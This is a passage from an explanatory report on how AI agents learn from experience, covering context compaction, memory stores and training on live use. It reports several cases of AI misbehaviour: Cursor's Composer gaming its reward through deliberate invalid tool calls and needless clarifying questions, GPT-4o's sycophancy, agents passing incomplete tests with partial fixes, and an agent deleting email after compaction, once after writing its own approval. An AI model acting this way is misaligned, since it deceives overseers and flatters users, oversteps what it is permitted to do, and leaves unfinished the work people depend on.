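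*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often something similar happens in software work. The study covered 1,136 successful runs by coding agents, using eight models, on 47 tasks from real software projects. A run counted as successful if the changed program passed a set of tests. For each task, the researchers merged several successful runs into a map of known routes to a solution, and they scored each run against a map built from other runs. A run scored well if it covered the known steps and moved in a sensible order from exploring the code to changing it and checking the change.

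By this measure, 20.2% of the successful runs were ideal, 69.1% were solid and 10.7% were what the researchers call lucky passes. Of the 122 lucky passes:

- 42 repeated similar attempts until one worked;
- 41 made a partial fix that passed because the tests were incomplete;
- 19 were short runs with no check of the result;
- 15 took an unusual but valid route;
- 5 spent far too long exploring.

Excluding the 15 valid routes, which hardly count as luck, lowers the share of lucky successes to about 9%. The share also depends on where the researchers drew the line between lucky and solid. It still varies widely between models, from 0.5% of successes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. A high success rate did not guarantee a good process. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky.

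Developers commonly build training sets by keeping every run that passed. Such a set would include partial fixes that should not have passed, and long series of retries that reached a correct result by a poor method. Sahoo and colleagues did not test whether removing these runs produces a better agent. The case for removal is probably strongest for partial fixes, since an agent that imitates them will learn to write incomplete code.

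### Where experience produces expertise

People face the same difficulties, and decades of practice do not always overcome them. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied the successes of fire commanders and other experts. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions:

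1. The environment must be regular enough that there are reliable cues to what will happen or what will work.
2. The person must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review in which James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were expert at some of their tasks but not others. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein consider this mixture normal, so it makes more sense to ask which tasks an agent can master than which occupations.

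The two conditions suggest the following expectations for a bank's agent.

| Task | Regularity | Feedback | Likely result of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing lost cards | High, since fixed rules apply | Quick and clear | Expertise, including the odd exceptions |
| Drafting replies to customers | Fairly high | Edits on the same day | Good command of the bank's style, mixed with some editors' personal taste |
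| Spotting fraud | Moderate, since fraudsters change their methods | Weeks later, and often missing | Skill with familiar schemes but not with new ones |
| Approving loans | Low, since few loans default and chance plays a large part | Years later, for approved loans only | Limited accuracy |
| Picking stocks | Close to zero | Quick, but mostly luck | Confidence without skill |

In some environments, a learner's own actions can make its wrong predictions look right. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often predicted that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. An agent that froze suspicious accounts could make a similar mistake if it counted every customer who then left the bank as a confirmed fraudster.

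Kahneman and Klein wrote about human intuition, and agents differ from people in some relevant ways. Any learner needs regularity, because nobody can learn a pattern that does not exist. But agents can get practice more easily, since many copies can work at once. Software can also do better than people when the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with statistical or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, while people did better in only 8. Much of the advantage came from consistency, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. A language model does not always do so. For loan approvals, the bank's agent might therefore do better by consulting a statistical model than by forming its own impressions from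 past cases.

### Cursor's training on live use

Programming meets both conditions unusually well, and companies have begun to train coding models on live use. By October 2025, Cursor was doing this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a huge record of which suggestions people accept.

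They explain the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and possible jumps to other parts of the code. The training method needs examples from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

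The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing fewer that they did not want.

Composer is a harder case, because it carries out whole tasks and its users respond in many ways. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle of about five hours:

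1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version.
2. It converts their responses into rewards and updates the weights.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to catch any serious loss of ability.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Agent edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor published them without error margins. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and that progress takes large batches of data, which few companies could collect in five hours.

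Composer also learned to game its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make such calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Another part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall steeply, and changed the reward.

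In both cases, Composer exploited missing feedback by avoiding difficult work in ways that Cursor did not record as failures. The bank's agent could do the same by passing hard cases to human colleagues if the bank scored only the cases the agent finished itself.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's cheating is more likely to be caught in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will object. This is true only when users can see the problem and Cursor records their objection. Each clarifying question, for example, looks reasonable to the user who receives it, so overuse shows up only in the totals.

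Cursor's updates go to all its users, so this training mostly teaches Composer what helps programmers in general. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organizations or types of work, which would come closer to the expertise the bank's agent lacks. But one organization would supply far less data.

### Learning from what users write

An agent might need much less data if it learns from the wording of replies as well as their tone. Wang and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. In their system, a judge model votes several times on whether each of the agent's responses was good, bad or neutral, based on the message that follows. The judge also decides whether that message contains a meaningful correction and, if so, condenses it into a short hint. Training uses both the rating and the hint to update the agent's weights.

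The users in this experiment were language models. One played a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, another played a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a third played a teacher who wanted friendly comments. None stated their preferences in the opening message. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to meet the user's preference three sessions in a row.

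| What the agent learned from | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and hints | 10.3 sessions | 15.0 sessions |
| Ratings only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes in a memory system (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Learning from hints alone was slow because many messages contain no usable hint, although each hint carries more information than a rating. Combining hints with ratings worked best, but for a single user it was no faster than keeping notes. The simulated users had simple preferences, such as wanting grading comments to be at least 100 tokens long, and applied them consistently. Real customers are less clear about what they want, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can learn a user's preferred style than that it can teach an agent a job.

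Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on the 14,000 conversations between real people and chatbots that contained a follow-up message, without using any ratings. The chatbots were older OpenAI models, so the models in training learned from complaints about another system's answers. Qwen3-8B still improved on every test, including one of following checkable instructions, where its score rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and a general test of chat answers, where its win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on the chat test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard problems that included mathematics and coding. Ordinary conversations evidently contain a usable signal, but the gains were in general helpfulness, not in knowledge of a particular workplace.

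### When approval taught the wrong lesson

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, more recent data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favor agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

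OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests generally looked good, but the ones it used to approve releases did not measure sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to go with the positive results and released the model.

The A/B tests could not independently check the new reward. They relied on ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them too. An agent's training signal and its test need different weaknesses. For the bank, that could mean training the agent on customer ratings but testing it on whether the card arrived.

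The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. In it, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide to whether advice was good, but it takes longer to observe, and by then much else will have affected it. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems, even when the A/B tests look good.

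## Learning within the context window

A colleague's correction enters the agent's context window as soon as it arrives, so the agent can use it for the rest of the session without storing it elsewhere. Suppose the bank's agent serves a queue of customers in one long session. At nine o'clock a card order fails, and a colleague explains that the agent must order the card before changing the address. At eleven another customer has lost his card and moved, and this time the agent orders the card first. Its weights haven't changed, but its context window now includes the failed attempt and the colleague's correction. Researchers call this in-context learning.

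Learning within the context window is the simplest form of learning on the job. Nobody has to train a model or design a memory store, and the lesson takes effect at once. The agent can also refer to the full record of what happened, including details nobody would have thought to write down. The learning lasts only until the session closes, or until the window fills up and the harness has to remove or shorten older text.

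### How a model uses earlier text

Models draw on earlier text through an operation called attention. For each token, every layer of the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query q with the key kᵢ of each earlier token and gives the earlier token the weight

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

where d is the number of entries in a key. The layer then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. When the second customer mentions a lost card, the text of the correction can receive a large weight and steer the model towards the new procedure.

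Learning within the context window works almost perfectly for simple lookups. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented facts about drugs, such as how strongly a numbered compound binds to a target, and asked for exact values. The model answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly with up to 7,000 facts, which took up 97.5% of its 200,000-token window. With 8,000 facts, the text exceeded the window and the request failed.

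### What a full window costs

Real work fills a context window quickly. If an agent produces 200,000 tokens per task and does five tasks a day, it fills a million-token window in one day. A working year of 250 days would fill 250 such windows, and a window ten times as large would last only two working weeks.

Long contexts also take a lot of computation and memory to process. Each token attends to all the tokens before it, so reading n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, and a text five times as long takes 25 times as many. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows in proportion to the text. A model with 60 layers that keeps 8 keys and 8 values per token in each layer, with 128 two-byte numbers in each key or value, needs 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 246 KB, per token. That comes to 246 GB for a million tokens. For much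 shorter sessions, *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 30 MB to 1.3 GB per session for a method that holds keys and values between a user's messages.

Providers pass these costs on every time the agent calls the model, which it does after each use of a tool. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so rereading a full window of a million tokens costs $8. The price falls to $0.20 if the provider still has its earlier computations on the same text in a cache. An agent that makes 250 calls in a day, while its window fills steadily from empty to a million tokens, rereads 125 million tokens. That costs $25 from the cache and $1,000 without it. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a cache lasts five minutes or an hour, depending on what the developer pays for, so a customer who takes longer than that to reply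 can make the next call far more expensive. OpenAI also doubles the input rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page for developers.

Answers can also get worse as a context grows. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a sharp drop in performance, known as context rot. Zahn and Chana's near-perfect scores are consistent with this, because their test involved looking up one clearly labelled number, which is much easier than working from a long record full of abandoned plans and outdated results.

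### How compaction works

Most harnesses deal with a growing context through compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describe much the same procedure:

1. The context grows past a threshold, often well before the window is full, or the developer's software requests compaction.
2. The agent normally pauses, though some systems write the summary in the background.
3. A model reads the history and summarizes it.
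4. The summary replaces the older turns. The harness may keep the last few turns word for word.
5. The agent continues from the shortened context.

*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* points out that if a harness waits to compact until the window is nearly full, the model has already worked for a long time with stale or mistaken text. Compacting at fixed intervals, on the other hand, can interrupt a half-finished step and remove information that the step needs. In the bank's case, that could happen between the card order and the address change.

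The bank may not be able to check the result either, because OpenAI returns the compacted material encrypted. To find out whether a rule was kept, the bank would have to test the agent's behavior.

### What compaction loses

Zahn and Chana measured the loss by putting 2,000 drug facts in Claude's context and having it compress them from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. They then tested it on 20 of the facts. It answered 40% correctly and replied that it did not have the information for the other 60%.

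The 60% figure is uncertain. It comes from only 20 questions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The summary also had room for only about 54 facts at their original length, so it is hard to see how it could have preserved 40% of 2,000. When Zahn and Chana repeated the test on four models, they found heavier losses at much milder compression. When the text was compressed to a fifth of its original length, the best model answered 45% of questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered none correctly. Unrelated numbers are also close to a worst case for summarization, since a summary cannot shorten them without dropping some. Zahn and Chana propose a rival system that stores facts outside the context, which gives them a reason to choose a hard test.

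Their second experiment is closer to office work. They scattered 20 project decisions through an 88-turn conversation. Each was mentioned once and differed from the usual choice, for example by retrying a failed request seven times instead of three. After one round of compaction, the model still had 91% of the decisions. This fell to 62% after two rounds and 46% after three. The model gave no warning about the missing decisions and went back to the usual choices.

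In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can still finish its task after compaction. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped each one partway through, and had one of twelve models cut the history to a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary. On average it finished 56.7% of the tasks, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. Some of the drop has other causes, since a few tasks would probably fail on a fourth attempt even without compaction, and the agent had no more steps than in its earlier successful run.

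The losses from compaction depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, where the findings existed only in the context, success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through the task to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In programming, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points, because more of the work was already in the code. Without any history or summary, the agent still finished 71.9% of the programming tasks from the three-quarter point, using only the files it had changed. The agent often repeated work until it ran out of steps when a summary left something out, and it tended to stop too early when a summary presented a guess as fact.

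Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a similar pattern in tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores barely changed between compacting at 160,000 tokens and at 380,000, although the lower threshold meant many more compactions. These agents could reread their own files, but the rebuilding task's three rules against cheating existed only in the context. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, despite instructions to keep constraints in the summaries. The cheating that occurred began before the first compaction, so the missing rules do not explain it.

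Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions, in which users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction. The summaries that followed preserved 81% of them. They dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. For the bank, this would mean that a summary is more likely to omit that the agent must not change a customer's address yet than that the customer needs a new card.

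*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested how much harm a lost rule can do. A user told an agent never to delete email without approval, and never gave it. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted email in 30 of 100 continuations afterwards. Repeating the rule after compaction reduced this to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted a message.

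Removing text can also help. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* tested a method that selects relevant passages from the history and keeps their original wording. On a test of long conversations, the method used less than a tenth of the text and was more accurate than restoring the whole history, by 20 points for one model and 41 for another. Those histories were only about 1,000 tokens long, so the result may not hold for a day's work.

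### The ARC-AGI-3 comparison

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, provides the clearest evidence of how much context handling matters. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so poorly on these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cutoff with compaction, the score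 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. The model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between calls and used compaction. These scores came from different reasoning settings, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also includes scores for both harnesses at the same setting.

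| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost, standard harness | Cost, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |

The model did about equally well at every setting when its earlier reasoning was available. Without that reasoning, it depended on thinking hard at each turn, presumably because it had to rediscover what it had already worked out. Keeping the reasoning and compaction changed together, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

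The results show that a frozen model can efficiently learn an unfamiliar environment from context alone. At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. It wrote rules and plans in its notes using its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3" for moving one colored mechanism.

This is still learning within one job. Both harnesses carry information through a single game, and if the model played the same game in a new session, it would have to discover the rules again. The games also have fixed rules and show the effect of each action immediately. At the bank, the useful lesson often comes from a different customer on a different day, and the bank has a good privacy reason not to keep all its customers' conversations in one context.

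### Whether context could be enough

Optimists expect longer windows and better notes to close most of this gap. In-context learning was the strongest system on Continual Learning Bench, which tests whether agents improve with practice. Models have also become much better at finding things in very long texts. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.3% on a retrieval test with 512,000 to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As an alternative to repeated summaries, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out. That should prevent many of the losses that Zahn and Chana measured, if the agent searches for the right things.

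Skeptics doubt that putting a large body of connected new ideas in a model's context window is enough for the model to use them. For example, a model trained only on 19th-century texts and given a million tokens of modern physics could look up the mass of an electron, but it might not be able to do new work in a subject where every idea depends on many others that are also new to it.

Some experiments support this doubt on a small scale. *CL-bench* (2026) set 1,899 tasks that required new knowledge, such as the rules of an unfamiliar system, from 500 supplied contexts. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 23.7%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the score is a poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra could do. But the contexts averaged only 10,400 tokens, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), so a longer window would not have helped. Twelve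 methods of managing the context also gained little over supplying all of it. Zahn and Chana found a similar weakness with questions that required combining two facts. With all 500 facts in its context, the model answered 6 of 19 correctly, compared with 15 when software first retrieved the relevant ones.

The optimists are probably right about rules like the one about lost cards, since a few hundred such rules would fit in a small part of any current window. Telling fraudsters from worried customers is harder because it may depend on weak patterns across thousands of conversations, and neither retrieval tests nor puzzle games measure whether a model can learn those from context. Codex's solution also goes beyond the context window. It stores notes and old windows outside the model, and these help only when the agent finds the right passage.

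## Memory stores that turn past work into written lessons

An agent can carry a lesson into later sessions if the harness saves it in a memory store outside the model. In many such stores, the lessons are short texts that the agent writes about its own past work. The harness records an episode, and the agent reflects on the episode and its feedback, then writes a lesson. The system checks the lesson against existing ones, merges any that overlap, and indexes the result. In a later task, the agent retrieves the lesson and applies it, and the system scores whether it helped. A fault at any of these steps can make the lesson useless or harmful.

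### One rule, step by step

In the lost-card case, the record should contain the customer's messages, the agent's tool calls, the rejected order and the colleague's correction. Full records are long, so some systems shorten them. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) kept an agent's reasoning about the web pages it visited instead of the pages themselves. Shortening the bank's record this way could drop the error message about the ten-day block.

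The agent then reflects on the record, and the lesson it writes depends heavily on the feedback. Ouyang and colleagues had no outside feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded, so they asked a model to judge. On a set of shopping tasks, the judge was right 72.7% of the time. Tablan and colleagues gave some of their agents corrections, and software compared the correct actions with the ones the agent had taken. For the lost card, the comparison would show the same two actions in the opposite order, so the agent would not have to guess what went wrong.

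Next, the agent writes the lesson. Tablan and colleagues ask for one sentence in WHEN-THEN form, which for the bank could be:

> WHEN a customer has lost a debit card and also wants a new address on the account, THEN order the replacement card for pickup at a branch before changing the address.

A rule's WHEN part must describe something a later agent can observe, and its THEN part must give the exact actions and values. If a rule based on a correction leaves out a decisive value, the software rejects it and lists what is missing. The agent may not include customers' names or reasons that no tool result supports. If the agent knows only that its attempt failed, it may record what to avoid but not guess at the right action.

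The most common mistake in writing a lesson is probably giving it the wrong scope. "Order cards before making any account changes" is too broad, because an agent following it would order a card before correcting a misspelled name, and the bank would print the misspelling on the card. A rule that applies only to customers who lost their card on a train is too narrow to be of much use.

Before the rule enters the store, the system compares it with existing rules. Spark, a memory system made by Tablan and colleagues' company, filters out malicious and low-value entries and counts a duplicate as extra evidence for the rule it repeats. Similar situations can call for different actions. Suppose another customer has lost his card and moved but cannot get to a branch, and a colleague passes his case to the fraud team. The agent should then write one rule that gives different actions depending on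 whether the customer can visit a branch. A careless merge might produce "consider ordering the card first", which would help with neither customer.

Indexing gives the rule a search key. Spark uses a question that a later agent might ask, such as "What comes first when a customer has lost a card and moved?" ReasoningBank uses the text of the original task. Many systems convert the key and the new query into lists of numbers, a and b, that represent their meaning, and rank the stored lessons by cosine similarity:

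cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Some systems compare texts by meaning, with a score close to 1 for a close match. Others count shared words and give rare words more weight. A keyword search can miss a rule that uses different words from the query, while a search by meaning may return a dozen other rules on the same topic, such as cards.

Systems also differ in what triggers a search for lessons. ReasoningBank adds lessons from the most similar past task before the agent begins, so the agent doesn't have to decide to search. But those lessons may not cover something that comes up later, such as a bank customer mentioning her new address halfway through the conversation. In Spark, the agent chooses when to search, and a reminder prompts it to search again if the situation changes.

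*REM* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, argues that agents often fail to reuse past experience even when they retrieve it, because the value of an experience depends on the state of the agent that receives it. For example, the card rule is useless to an agent that finds it after changing the address.

Finally, the system scores the rule. In Spark, the agent rates the lessons it retrieved, and the ratings affect their rank in later searches. Tablan and colleagues tie these ratings to the outcome, so a lesson that recommended a failed approach counts as wrong, however convincing it sounded. A good rule can still get a low rating for a failure it didn't cause, such as an order that failed because the card system was down for an hour.

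### What different systems store and how they update it

Reflexion (2023) saved an agent's comments on a failed attempt for use in its next attempt at the same task. ExpeL extracted lessons for new tasks from both successes and failures, and Agent Workflow Memory turned successful trajectories into general workflows. According to *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), free-text memories like these are hard to maintain as they grow, because lessons go out of date, repeat each other or conflict.

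After each task, ReasoningBank has a model write up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. It adds them to the store without merging or deleting anything. Its main improvement is learning from failures. On the shopping tasks, including failures raised its success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%, while including them in Agent Workflow Memory lowered that system's rate from 44.4% to 42.2%.

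Mem0 is a long-term memory for conversational assistants, so it mainly stores facts. In its original 2025 design, a model extracts facts from each exchange, looks up similar ones in the store, and decides whether to add a new entry, update or delete an old one, or change nothing. This design suits information with one current value, such as a customer's preferred branch. It is riskier for procedures, because one bad update can replace a rule that worked.

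*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a system designed to avoid such losses. ACE keeps a playbook of short entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. One model attempts the task, another extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into new entries, though the same model can fill all three roles. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the playbook, updates the counts and removes near-duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole text.

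Rewriting all of an agent's notes at once can make it less accurate, as happened in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet. After 60 steps, its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

| | ReasoningBank | Mem0 (2025 design) | ACE |
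|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Strategies and warnings from past tasks | Facts from conversations | Strategies, facts and common mistakes, with counts |
| How it updates | Adds new items only | A model adds, updates or deletes entries | Code adds entries, updates counts and removes near-duplicates |
| What the agent sees | Items from the most similar past task | Entries that match a search | The whole playbook |
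| Main risk | Wrong lessons stay in the store | A bad update replaces a good entry | The playbook becomes long, and wrong entries reach every task |

ACE also shows how much a store depends on feedback. In a test of labelling terms in financial reports, accuracy was 70.7% without a playbook. With one, it rose to 76.7% when the system saw the correct answer after each question, but fell to 67.3% when it did not. On a second financial test, which involved calculations, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% even without the correct answers. Perhaps a model can check its arithmetic more easily than its choice among 139 labels.

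### The banking experiment

Tablan and colleagues ran an unusually direct test of whether written lessons help with customer service. They used 97 banking tasks, each a conversation with a customer played by another language model. A task counted as solved if the bank's database ended in the correct state. A program could check this exactly for all but one task. Every agent, including the baseline, could search the bank's policy documents.

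The agents attempted each task four times, or 388 conversations per condition. They tried every task once before repeating any. Some agents were told only whether they had succeeded. Others also received a correction after each failure, which gave the full sequence of correct actions. The agents wrote lessons only after a conversation had ended, so they could not save a confident mistake halfway through. In another experiment, each model used the finished store that the other had built from corrections, but could not add to it.

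| Model | Memory | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Its own lessons from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Its own lessons from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Store built by Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own lessons from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
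| Claude Sonnet 5 | Store built by Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 |

For Mistral Large, verdicts alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The gain from verdicts is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points, compared with 5.7 to 15.7 points for corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 gained even more points from corrections, so memory helped the stronger model too.

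The improvement came between attempts, as one would expect if the lessons caused it. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Mistral Large also solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory when it had corrections, compared with 5 when it had verdicts.

Lessons from verdicts gave more consistent results, however. When Mistral Large solved a task with their help, it solved the same task on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for lessons from corrections and 61% with no memory. Verdicts mostly preserved solutions that the agent had found itself, while corrections let it attempt harder tasks that it could not yet do reliably.

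Mistral Large scored 3.1% in all three conditions on pass^4, which requires success on all four attempts. But an agent that fails once, learns the rule and then succeeds three times still scores zero, so pass^4 cannot detect this kind of learning.

### Reading another model's lessons

Both models did better with the other's store than with no memory. Mistral Large also did better with Claude Sonnet 5's lessons than with its own, solving 28.9% of tasks compared with an average of 17.0%. The comparison is uneven, because the 17.0% includes the first attempts, when Mistral Large's own store was still filling up, whereas the borrowed store was complete from the start. By its fourth attempt, Mistral Large was solving 23.7% of tasks with its own lessons, which is much closer to its result with the borrowed ones.

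The amount of transfer also depended on what the model that built the store had learned. Claude Sonnet 5 had solved 49 of the tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, and Mistral Large solved about 31% of its attempts at them using Claude Sonnet 5's store. Mistral Large had solved only 7 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 never solved without memory. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on those with Mistral Large's store was about the same, but with so few tasks the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 63%.

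These results show that one model can use another's notes. But many of the rules came from corrections the benchmark supplied, so it's still unclear whether a model benefits from another's discoveries.

### How far the banking results reach

Each task came back four times, and the corrections contained its solution. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent was not simply copying stored answers, because the customer's wording varied and the agent had to recognize when a rule applied. That skill is useful at a bank where the same problems recur, but the experiment did not test new kinds of task. The first attempts suggest that lessons from one task did little to help with others. When the agent first tried the later tasks, the store already held lessons from the earlier ones, yet first-attempt success was about the same as without memory.

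The solutions also helped less than one might expect. Claude Sonnet 5 still failed 49 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt, although it had received the correct actions after every earlier failure. Some of the difficulty must lie in carrying out the actions. In published results on the same benchmark, the best models solved only about 40% of tasks even with the essential documents in their instructions.

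The feedback was also perfect, but at a real bank corrections would sometimes be late, missing or wrong. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once, and used only Mistral Large to test learning from verdicts alone. They also have a commercial interest in the result. The experiment is good evidence that accurate corrections can help with recurring problems, but weak evidence that an agent's expertise will keep growing for months.

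### Rewriting can damage good lessons

A store that runs for months has to manage thousands of lessons. One way to do this is consolidation, in which a model merges many separate lessons into fewer general ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated consolidation can destroy the lessons' value.

In one test, the researchers used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. In these puzzles, the solver works out from examples how to transform a colored grid. The researchers gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a set of written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

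A model is likely to score somewhat lower on a second try at puzzles selected because it had solved them all. A repeat of the experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds, over ten runs on 33 puzzles.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested which part of the process caused the damage by giving the model the same solutions in the same order but limiting how it could change the memory store.

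| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
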